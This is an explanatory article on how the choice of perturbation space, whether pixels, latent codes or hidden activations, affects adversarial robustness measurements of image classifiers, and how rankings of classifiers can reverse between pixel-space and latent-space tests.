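# Perturbation space choice in adversarial robustness evaluation of neural networks

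## Perturbation spaces, budgets and measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. The subject grew out of the discovery that an attacker can make an otherwise accurate neural network misidentify the object in a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a network recognises a picture of a robin with 98 per cent confidence, but misclassifies it after the picture's colour values are changed by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. Such an altered input is called an *adversarial example*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more broadly, for any input designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous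 output.

Researchers measure adversarial robustness by taking test inputs, searching for changes of limited size that make the model fail, and counting how often it fails. The search requires a set of numbers to change and a way to measure the size of the change. The *perturbation space* is the space in which an attack makes its change and limits its size. Researchers usually change pixels, but they can also change the compressed code from which a generative model produces an image, or the activations inside the network under test. A change that is small in one space can be large in another, so testing in a different space may reverse the ranking of two models.

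### The standard test

Write $x$ for an input, such as an image given as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $y$ for its correct label. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network (with parameters $\theta$) puts less probability on the correct label. The standard test looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a *budget* $\epsilon$:

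$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The set of all perturbations within the budget is an *Lp ball* around the input, and $p$ selects the norm, meaning the rule for measuring length. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i |\delta_i|$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single number, however many others change. Digital images store each red, green and blue value on 256 levels, which is why budgets appear as fractions of 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels.

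These norms restrict very different things. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If an attacker moves every one of them by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

For the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten classes, the same calculation gives a maximum L2 distance of about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. The L-infinity attacker can therefore move an image about three and a half times as far in L2 distance as the L2 attacker can. But the L2 attacker can use the whole 0.5 on one colour value and change it by nearly 128 levels instead of 8. Neither ball contains the other, so "a small change to the pixels" is ambiguous unless the norm is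 specified.

A budget is one part of a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker does not and may have to build the attack on a substitute model, or surrogate, and hope that it also works on the real one. This is called a *transfer attack*. Carlini and colleagues also note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker can edit the model's input features directly. That is reasonable for the pixels of an image file, but much less so for malware, where the features describe a program that still has to run.

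### How the search works

Nobody can check every point in the ball, and solving the maximisation exactly is intractable even for small networks. Researchers therefore rely on approximate searches, above all *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. PGD and its refinements have since become almost universal, according to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*. Under an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

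1. Start from the original image or from a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Project the result back into the ball: wherever the total change exceeds $\epsilon$, cut it back to $\epsilon$, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
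5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and if time allows start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

With a step of 2/255, a value that starts at its original level and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the 8/255 limit after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead scales the whole perturbation down to length $\epsilon$.

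Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But this evidence that PGD finds the worst case concerns the loss, which is only a proxy for misclassification. A search that only maximises the loss can select a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Liu and colleagues give an example with ten labels. One perturbation of an image leaves the correct label with a probability of 30.25 per cent and its nearest rival with 20.24 per cent, so the attack fails, at a loss of 1.196. Another perturbation of the same image leaves the correct label with 34.74 per cent but raises a rival to 57.45 per cent, so the attack succeeds, at a lower loss of 1.057.

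The same search also serves as a defence. *Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training objective. With $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training data, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the network on the attacked images with their correct labels. The choice of $S$ matters for any later comparison. If a network was trained against L-infinity changes to pixels, a test in the same space with the same budget may overstate its robustness relative to a model trained against different perturbations.

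### Robust accuracy, success rate and minimum distance

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because the failures it finds are real but it may miss others. To tighten the bound, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the inputs for which the earlier attacks did not fool the model.

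*Attack success rate* can rank models differently from robust accuracy because the two measures can have different denominators. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) count the success of untargeted attacks only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose model P has 95 per cent accuracy on clean images and 50 per cent under attack, while model Q has 60 and 40. P has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on 45 of P's 95 correct answers (47 per cent) and 20 of Q's 60 (33 per cent), so Q is more robust by attack success rate.

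The *minimum adversarial distance* of an input is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the model fail on it, and researchers report its mean or median over a test set. Measuring it doesn't require choosing a budget. The distances for the whole test set also determine the robust accuracy at every budget $\epsilon$, which is the share of inputs whose minimum distance exceeds $\epsilon$ (an input that the model already misclassifies has distance zero). The ranking of two models can depend on the budget. Suppose model A fails on half of its inputs at distance 1 and on the other half at distance 10, while model B fails on all of its inputs at distance 4. Model B's robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 2 and 0% at a budget of 5, while model A's is 50% at both.

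Such crossings occur in real data. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 defences and found that the order of two defences under the same attack could change with the budget or the number of steps. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets. This sensitivity to budget also complicates comparisons between spaces. If a ranking at one pixel budget differs from a ranking at one latent budget, part of the difference may come from the choice of budgets, and the two rankings alone cannot separate that from the effect of the space.

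### Encoders, decoders and generative models

Most alternatives to pixel space depend on two networks. An *encoder* turns an input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $z$, its *latent code*, and a *decoder* turns the code back into something like the input. The set of possible codes is the *latent space*. For example, *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) uses a 50-number code for each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset.

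A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is such a pair in which the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the code, and the code is drawn at random from the distribution they define. Both networks are trained to rebuild the input accurately while keeping the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. In a well-trained VAE, similar codes therefore decode to similar images, and a code drawn from the simple distribution decodes to a plausible new image.

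A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also provides a decoder, called the generator, but trains it against a second network, the discriminator. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A plain GAN has no encoder, so an attacker who wants to start from a given photograph must first search for a code that reproduces it.

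Whichever model supplies the decoder, it rarely reproduces the input image exactly, so an attack that starts from the image's code is already some distance from the original before it makes any adversarial change. There may also be images that the decoder cannot produce from any code.

### Four choices behind the phrase "latent attack"

Surveys commonly sort attacks by space. Guo and colleagues use the headings pixel-space, physically realizable and latent-space, and describe latent-space attacks as manipulating a model's intermediate representations or embeddings instead of its raw inputs. The label is convenient, but it combines four decisions that an attack's designer makes separately.

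*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) optimises an image's latent code rather than its pixels. It encodes the image with the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and updates the code over 150 steps. Each step decodes the code, passes the resulting image through a surrogate classifier and adjusts the code to increase the classifier's loss.

**Where the budget applies.** The same attack sets its budget in pixels. Shaar and colleagues compare the decoded image with the original and penalise any colour value that differs by more than 16/255. They reject clipping the code because a limit on the code has no principled connection to a limit on pixels. The penalty is soft, so a decoded image can exceed 16/255 in places, and the autoencoder's error uses up part of the budget. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*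 (2023), the attacker instead measures the change to the code, as a Euclidean distance, with no direct limit on how much the decoded image may change.

**Where the attack computes its loss.** The "latent attack" of Kos, Fischer and Song is a pixel attack by the definition of a perturbation space, because it optimises pixels and penalises large changes to them. It uses latent space only for its goal, which is to make the encoder map the altered image to the code of a quite different target image. In their scenario, a sender compresses a picture with a VAE, and the receiver decodes a picture of the attacker's choosing. On MNIST, the decoder reconstructed almost every altered digit as a zero, with an average L2 change to the input of 2.96.

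Some perturbations cannot be submitted as inputs. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh et al., 2019) adds a perturbation directly to the activations of a hidden layer, and scales the budget at each layer to the displacement that ordinary pixel attacks cause there. Networks that adversarial training had made robust to pixel attacks were more fragile at these inner layers. However, an outsider who can only upload images cannot alter the activations directly.

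Kumari and colleagues then searched for pixel changes that would reproduce the harmful activations. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy was 47.46 per cent under this attack and 47.41 per cent under ten steps of PGD. On MNIST, the attack was somewhat stronger than 100 steps of PGD, with robust accuracies of 90.78 and 92.52 per cent respectively. Most of the extra weakness inside the network disappeared when the attack had to use real inputs, probably because few images within the budget can produce the harmful activations. The lack of a matching input matters less for training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturb activations to harden a model against failures for which they have no triggering input.

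| Attack | Variable | Budget | Loss | Submittable input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on an image | pixels | pixels | classifier output | yes |
| Shaar and colleagues | VAE code | pixels, after decoding | classifier output | yes |
| Kos and colleagues | pixels | pixels | VAE code | yes |
| *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* | VAE code | VAE code | decoder output | only for someone who can write to the code |
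| Kumari and colleagues, before the pixel search | hidden activations | hidden activations | classifier output | no |

The budget affects a ranking most directly because it determines which changes count as small. The choice of search variable has a less direct effect. If a pixel attack and a latent attack share a pixel budget, every image the latent search is allowed to produce also lies in the pixel ball, so a perfect pixel search would succeed at least as often against a model the attacker knows. If the latent search succeeds more often in a test, the result is what *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls hardness inversion, which is higher measured robustness against a strictly more powerful attacker. The usual explanation is that the pixel search was weak.

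This argument does not apply to transfer attacks, because the attacker optimises against one model and tests the result on another. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the latent attack of Shaar and colleagues and its strongest competitor both fooled ResNet-50 every time. Averaged over nine networks, the latent attack succeeded on 89.9 per cent of images and the competitor on 83.4 per cent. Searching through the decoder seems to lead to smoother changes that more networks are sensitive to.

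### Size, label preservation and realism

A budget limits the *size* of a change. Researchers care about size mostly because they expect limiting it to guarantee *label preservation*, meaning that a person would still give the altered input its original label. Croce and colleagues say their thresholds follow established values chosen to leave the true label unchanged. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) writes the size limit as $D(x,x')<\epsilon$ for some distance $D$. He writes label preservation as a separate condition that doesn't involve distance, $g(x')=g(x)$, where $g$ is an oracle that always gives the true label.

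Lp distance can be a poor measure of how much an image changes to a human viewer. A slight rotation preserves a picture's meaning but produces a large Lp distance, since nearly every pixel takes a new value. Removing a few important edges can change what people see at a small Lp distance. Perturbations of the same size can also look very different. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) shows an image with faint noise all over it beside the same image with a conspicuous patch, both with the same L2 distortion.

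In latent space, perturbation size is even less closely tied to whether an image keeps its label. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) describes attacks that change the features inside a decoder. Even small perturbations near the latent code can change what the image shows, while perturbations near the output behave much like changes to pixels. If an attack turns a 7 into a clear 1 and the classifier answers "1", the evaluation counts a correct answer as a successful attack.

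*Realism* is the degree to which the changed input could pass for real data or for a working object of its kind. The convincing 1 is realistic but has lost its label, while a cat under faint coloured static keeps its label but doesn't look like a photograph a camera would take. No single number measures size, label and realism together, although papers often report one as if it did. Two measures are especially common.

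**LPIPS**, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It replaces pixel differences with differences between the activations of a trained image network:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

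LPIPS compares two images using their activations at several layers $l$ of a neural network. At each position $(h,w)$ in a layer of $H_l \times W_l$ positions, it scales the vector of activations across channels to length one, which gives $\hat y$. It then subtracts one image's scaled vector from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight from $w_l$, and sums the squares. These sums are averaged over the positions in each layer, and the averages are added across layers. A lower value means the images are more similar.

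Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. They showed volunteers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this task, and people agree with one another 73.9 per cent of the time. Plain L2 distance scores 63.2 per cent, while three image networks score between 67.0 and 68.9 per cent before any fitting. The networks close roughly half the gap between L2 and human agreement on these small patches, with distortions such as blur, noise and colour shifts.

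LPIPS measures the size of a perturbation in a way that matches human perception better than Lp norms do. It does not measure whether the true label has changed, since repainting a car may produce a larger LPIPS distance than erasing the stroke that separates two digits, even though only the second edit changes the label. It also does not measure realism, because it only compares an image with its original. LPIPS is itself a differentiable network, so an attacker can use it as a budget in place of an Lp norm.

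**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares whole sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as a way to grade image generators. The procedure feeds every image of both sets through Inception-v3, a trained classifier, and records the features at a late layer. It then summarises each set by the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of its features, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution, and computes

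$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

where the subscript $w$ marks the real images and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value rose steadily in the original experiments as noise, blur or black rectangles spoiled more of the images, so it does register a loss of realism.

FID does not measure how much any single image has changed, and it ignores which altered image belongs to which original. If a test set had equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an attack turned every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat, FID could stay close to zero even though every image's correct label had changed. Guo and colleagues list FID among the measures of imperceptibility, which seems a mistake, because an attack can alter every picture beyond recognition and still have a very low FID. FID also needs a large sample. The original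 experiments used 50,000 generated images, and the Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, so a thousand adversarial examples are too few even to determine a covariance matrix of full rank.

Label preservation has no formula of this kind. Someone has to look at the images, or trust that the budget was small enough.

### How a change of space reverses a ranking

Two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Let a decoder turn the code $(z_1,z_2)$ into the input

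$$(x_1,x_2)=(10\,z_1,\ 0.1\,z_2)$$

so that it stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other tenfold. Start at the origin. Classifier A fails once $x_1$ reaches 0.5, and classifier B fails once $x_2$ reaches 0.2. The shortest route to failure runs straight along one axis in each case.

| | Minimum distance in input space | Minimum distance in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.5 | 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 |
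| Classifier B | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 |
| More robust | A | B |

Perturbations within an input budget of 0.3 can make classifier B fail but not classifier A. With a latent budget of 0.1, the reverse is true. Neither the classifiers nor the points at which they fail change between the two cases.

The order reverses because the decoder stretches one direction 100 times as much as the other, while A's lead in input space is a factor of only 2.5. If the decoder had multiplied both directions by ten, all latent distances would have shrunk by the same factor and A would have stayed ahead. Real decoders are nonlinear, so the same reasoning holds approximately for small steps, with stretching factors that differ from one image to the next.

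The example also shows that the budget and the search variable are separate choices. If an attacker searches over codes but measures the budget on the decoded input, the minimum distances are again 0.5 and 0.2, because this decoder can reach every input. Without $z_2$, the decoder produces only inputs of the form $(10\,z_1, 0)$. No code can then break B, so B appears more robust even under an input budget, but only because the decoder cannot produce the inputs that would break it.

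The right ranking depends on whether the evaluation concerns deliberate tampering or errors on ordinary data. If an attacker can set $x_1$ and $x_2$ freely, the input distances are the more relevant measure. The latent distances are more informative about errors on ordinary data when the codes follow a standard normal distribution, as VAE training encourages. A's point of failure then lies 0.05 standard deviations from the mean. If the correct label stayed the same throughout, A would fail on about 48 per cent of the inputs that the decoder generates at random, and B would fail on about 2 per cent.

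When there are more than two models, researchers use a *rank correlation* to measure how well two rankings agree. It is +1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The most common version is Spearman's. In a list of five models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9, so values from such short lists are coarse and a single model can change them a lot.

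## Five image classifiers ranked in pixel space and in latent space

The two-dimensional example shows that a change of space can reverse a ranking. Testing whether this happens with trained networks requires a latent attack that causes real classifier mistakes without the decoder drawing a different object. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) builds such an attack using the idea of a *data manifold*. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Realistic images form a much thinner set, the manifold. Tilting a letter or making it bolder moves the image along the manifold, while adding static moves it off.

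In their definition, an *on-manifold adversarial example* is an altered image that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. A handwritten 5 that has turned into a 6 therefore doesn't count.

### Searching through a decoder

Nobody knows the true manifold of handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues approximate it with a VAE-GAN, which is a variational autoencoder whose decoder also trains against a discriminator. The attack encodes a test image as $z=\mathrm{enc}(x)$ and looks for a change $\zeta$ to the code that solves

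$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\eta=0.3$ is the budget. The search runs through the decoder as in the attack of Shaar and colleagues, but here the budget is in latent space too. The codes have ten entries, and the attack keeps each of them between −2 and 2, where most of the decoder's training codes lie.

The budget alone can't guarantee that a perturbed image keeps its true label, so each class has its own separately trained encoder and decoder. A decoder trained only on 5s is unlikely to produce a good 6, but a poor one may still produce a 5 that looks like something else.

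Stutz and colleagues made a dataset called FONTS to have one case without that uncertainty. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Each image's latent code is the list of those transformation settings, and the program that renders the letter is a perfect decoder. The other datasets were EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces, classified as male or female). On EMNIST, typical successful attacks changed a visible feature, such as the tail of an 8. On CelebA, most of the resulting images were not very realistic.

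### On-manifold attacks and test error

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks per training set size. Test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell as the training set grew. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder approximated the data manifold less well. The success rate of ordinary PGD on pixels hardly changed with test error, except for adversarially trained networks.

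Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization", meaning accuracy on new data from the same source. They reason that the source could have produced any on-manifold example, so a failure on one is an ordinary error that the test set happened not to contain. That seems right for each failure, but the plots don't fully support "essentially". Test error is an average over random images, while the attack searches for the worst image near each one. A network can therefore have a low test error even if most test images have a misclassified image near them. The experiment also varies only the amount of training data, which could lower both test error and on-manifold failures without one determining the other. They limit their companion claim, that better generalisation doesn't harm pixel robustness, to a fixed architecture and training method.

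The same experiments show why the pixel attack behaves so differently. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues ran PGD on pixels and searched for the image on the known manifold nearest to each adversarial example. This was nearly always the original test image, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at a right angle. How a network classifies images in those perpendicular directions has little bearing on its accuracy, because no test image lies there.

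If on-manifold failures are ordinary errors, training on them should improve accuracy. It improved accuracy strongly on FONTS, especially with few training images, less on EMNIST, and only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing the learned decoder with adversarially chosen shifts and rotations restored the benefit, which suggests that the decoder was the problem. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar advantage for an AI-generated image detector built on CLIP, a large pretrained network. Training on attacks that altered the image generator's starting code improved the detector's generalisation much more than training on pixel attacks.

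### A latent budget derived from noise

Stutz and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) is the main source for comparing training methods in pixel space and latent space. Buzhinsky and colleagues also used a model of random noise to justify their choice of latent distance.

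Let $l$ be the code of an image, in a latent space where codes follow a standard normal distribution. The noisy code is

$$l'=\frac{l+\varepsilon\,\delta l}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},\qquad \delta l\sim N(0,I)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise strength, not a perturbation budget. Each entry of $l$ has variance 1 and the noise adds $\varepsilon^2$, so dividing the sum by $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ restores the variance to 1. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so the noisy codes have the same distribution as the original ones. Without the division, the codes would have larger norms than those the decoder was trained on, and the images would deteriorate. At $\varepsilon=0$ the code doesn't change, and as $\varepsilon$ grows the result approaches a fresh random code for the same class.

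For a fixed $l$, the noisy code is normally distributed around the shortened code $l_1=l/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, with variance $\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ in every entry. Writing $\Delta l=l'-l_1$, its log-likelihood is

$$\log p(l')=\text{const}-\frac{1+\varepsilon^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\|\Delta l\|_2^2$$

The likelihood of the noise $\Delta l$ depends only on its length and falls as that length grows. Setting a minimum likelihood is therefore the same as setting a maximum $\|\Delta l\|_2$, so the noise model leads to an L2 ball in latent space. Buzhinsky and colleagues divide the length by the square root of the number of entries, so that a typical code has length about 1.

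The budget is centred on the shortened code rather than the image's original code. The code shrinks by 10.6 per cent before the attack begins with $\varepsilon=0.5$, and by 29.3 per cent with $\varepsilon=1$. Shorter codes decode to more average-looking members of the class, though in these experiments the images stayed close to the originals.

"Likelihood" here means probability density, which can mislead in high dimensions. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, random noise has a typical scaled length of $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.45$, and with 511 entries nearly every draw is within a few per cent of that. An adversarial change of length 0.09 has a higher density than any of those draws, but random noise would practically never be that short. The budget limits how far the attacker moves the code, but a change within the budget would not necessarily occur naturally.

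### The search and the two scores

The attack runs PGD on the latent code instead of the pixels, searching within the ball around the shortened code. It lowers a score that is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Each step scales the gradient to a fixed length, and the search stops at the first misclassification or after a set number of steps.

The search for the shortest harmful perturbation begins at zero with a very large ball and a small step size. The length of the first harmful perturbation found becomes the ball's radius for the next attempt, and the step size shrinks in proportion.

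The *severity* is the average of those shortest lengths over the images, which is the mean minimum adversarial distance defined earlier. A higher severity means a more robust network. Buzhinsky and colleagues measure it in both pixel space and latent space. They also measure *latent accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier still gets right when the attacker has a fixed latent budget. They compute latent severity and latent accuracy on reconstructions of real test images and separately on images generated from random codes. The figures below are for reconstructions.

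### The classifiers and the reversal

The five kinds of classifier differ in their training:

- The *undertrained* network stops after one pass through the training images (100,000 random draws), which deliberately leaves it less accurate.
- The *ordinary* network continues for up to seven more passes.
- The *augmented* network trains on images with small geometric changes, colour distortions and erased patches.
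- The *noise-trained* network sees images under heavy, visible Gaussian noise. This was a cheaper substitute for adversarial training with PGD.
- The last network combines augmentation and noise.

The three tasks are recognising MNIST digits, classifying CelebA faces by gender, and telling bedrooms from churches in LSUN scene photographs. The MNIST decoder comes from a GAN with 64-dimensional latent codes. The other two tasks use PIONEER, a generative autoencoder with 511-dimensional latent codes, on 128 by 128 pixel images. Each class has its own generative model, as in Stutz and colleagues' work.

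In the first CelebA experiment, the noise-trained classifier had a pixel severity of 0.0143 and the ordinary one 0.0041, so an attacker needed a pixel change about 3.5 times as large to defeat the noise-trained one. In latent space, at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the noise-trained classifier scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, 0.0957 compared with 0.0972.

Buzhinsky and colleagues later repeated the comparison with three networks of each kind, and the table gives the averages. The latent scores are for $\varepsilon=0.5$, and latent accuracy uses a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets.

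| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel severity (L2) | Latent severity | Latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | undertrained | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| | ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| | augmented | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| | noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| | both | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |
| LSUN | undertrained | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.065 | 31.7% |
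| | ordinary | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.098 | 44.4% |
| | augmented | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.099 | 41.5% |
| | noise | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.103 | 37.6% |
| | both | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.094 | 32.2% |
| MNIST | undertrained | 98.0% | 0.0680 | 0.302 | 40.6% |
| | ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0747 | 0.339 | 47.3% |
| | augmented | 98.8% | 0.1152 | 0.347 | 45.4% |
| | noise | 98.9% | 0.1666 | 0.336 | 43.4% |
| | both | 98.3% | 0.1696 | 0.342 | 40.3% |

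The reversal also occurs on CelebA, where it is larger. Noise training multiplies the ordinary network's pixel severity by about four but lowers its latent severity by about 7 per cent. The undertrained networks come last in both spaces, and the other four rank in exactly opposite orders in the two spaces.

The results on LSUN are less consistent. The noise-trained networks have six times the pixel severity of the ordinary ones and also a higher latent severity, 0.103 compared with 0.098. But their latent accuracy is lower, 37.6 per cent compared with 44.4, partly because they misclassify about 10 per cent of the reconstructed images before any attack, while the ordinary networks misclassify 3.4 per cent. The ranking within latent space therefore depends on whether the measure is a mean distance or accuracy at a fixed budget.

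The pixel and latent severity rankings agree best on MNIST. Their Spearman correlation, calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.5 on MNIST, 0.4 on LSUN and 0 on CelebA. However, much of the agreement on MNIST comes from the undertrained networks at the bottom of both rankings, and latent accuracy gives a correlation of −0.4 on the same dataset. MNIST is also the least trustworthy of the three latent tests because its perturbations are long enough to push the codes into regions where the generator had no training.

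### The link with clean accuracy

On CelebA, clean accuracy perfectly predicts the classifiers' ranking on both latent scores. On LSUN and MNIST, it predicts latent accuracy fairly well (rank correlations of 0.6 and 0.8) but latent severity poorly (−0.2 and 0.2). Buzhinsky and colleagues report an association between clean accuracy and all their latent scores, based on plots that pool the individual CelebA and LSUN networks. The averages within each dataset support that conclusion more strongly for latent accuracy than for latent severity.

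Part of the association arises because an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts against its latent accuracy. This can't explain all of it. On CelebA reconstructions, the ordinary networks are only 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the noise-trained ones without an attack (98.4 against 96.2 per cent), but 7.2 points more accurate under attack.

Buzhinsky and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. The simpler one, which resembles an argument by Stutz and colleagues, is that clean accuracy and the latent attack both measure failures on natural images, the first on random ones and the second on the worst ones nearby. The other starts from earlier pixel-space experiments, in which networks that withstood random noise also tended to withstand adversarial changes. The noise model leaves the distribution of latent codes unchanged,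 so a classifier's average accuracy under latent noise equals its accuracy on images from the generative model. If the pixel-space relation also holds in latent space, robustness there should follow clean accuracy.

The connection is exact for a linear boundary, as in the two-dimensional example. Moving the boundary away from the centre of a class both reduces the errors and lengthens the shortest path to an error. A neural network combined with a decoder is far from linear, and Buzhinsky and colleagues did not test whether the connection holds in that case.

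### Why the robust networks need larger pixel changes

Noise training still affects the results of the latent attack. At similar latent distances, the adversarial images that fool the robust classifiers are further from the originals in pixel space than those that fool the ordinary ones.

This follows almost directly from the pixel results. No adversarial image, however it is produced, can be closer to the starting image in pixel distance than the shortest pixel perturbation that works on that image. On CelebA that minimum is on average about four times as large for the noise-trained networks, so the latent attack has to move the image at least that far in pixel space. It can do so without a longer latent step because the decoder stretches some latent directions more than others. A step that changes the shape of a face or the colour of the hair alters many pixels by a large amount, while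 an equally long step in another direction may hardly be visible. The search against a noise-trained network ends up in directions that cause large pixel changes.

### How firm the reversal is

The first CelebA experiment is weak evidence for a reversal by itself, because the latent gap was only 1.5 per cent, measured on 600 images. Even if the standard deviation of the shortest distances across images were only half their mean, the standard error of each average would be about $0.5/\sqrt{600}$, or 2 per cent of the mean. The repeat with three networks of each kind is more convincing, since the gap grew to 7 per cent and the latent scores on generated images showed the same order. The evidence is still stronger that noise training's fourfold advantage disappears in latent space. The noise-trained networks are slightly worse there or about equal, depending on the dataset and the score.

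Another weakness is that about half of the shortest CelebA perturbations found at $\varepsilon=0.5$ produced visible artefacts, although the altered codes had a higher likelihood than the originals. A decoder can produce poor images from codes with high likelihood, and misclassifying such an image is not a natural mistake. At $\varepsilon=1$ the images looked better and the five kinds of classifier ranked in the same order on CelebA, with severities of 0.088 for the ordinary networks and 0.079 for the noise-trained ones, so the artefacts probably do not explain the whole result. The generative models were weaker on LSUN, particularly for churches, where the generated images had an FID of 67, compared with 13 to 16 for the CelebA faces.

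No one relabeled the adversarial images either, so the scores show only that the classifier's decision changed, not whether the correct label did. Buzhinsky and colleagues note that gender is not well defined for a generated image of a person who does not exist.

The search may also favour one kind of network. PGD gives an upper bound on the shortest distance, and nobody had tested it in latent space as thoroughly as Mądry and colleagues had in pixel space. If PGD works less well against ordinary networks than against noise-trained ones, it exaggerates the ordinary networks' severity, and this alone could produce the reversal. Buzhinsky and colleagues used 12 restarts to reduce this risk. For the shortest distances on CelebA and LSUN, they used a single slow run after checking that restarts made no significant difference.

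Finally, the networks are tiny. The first ones had about 300,000 parameters, and the fifteen in each later comparison had between 17,000 and 497,000.

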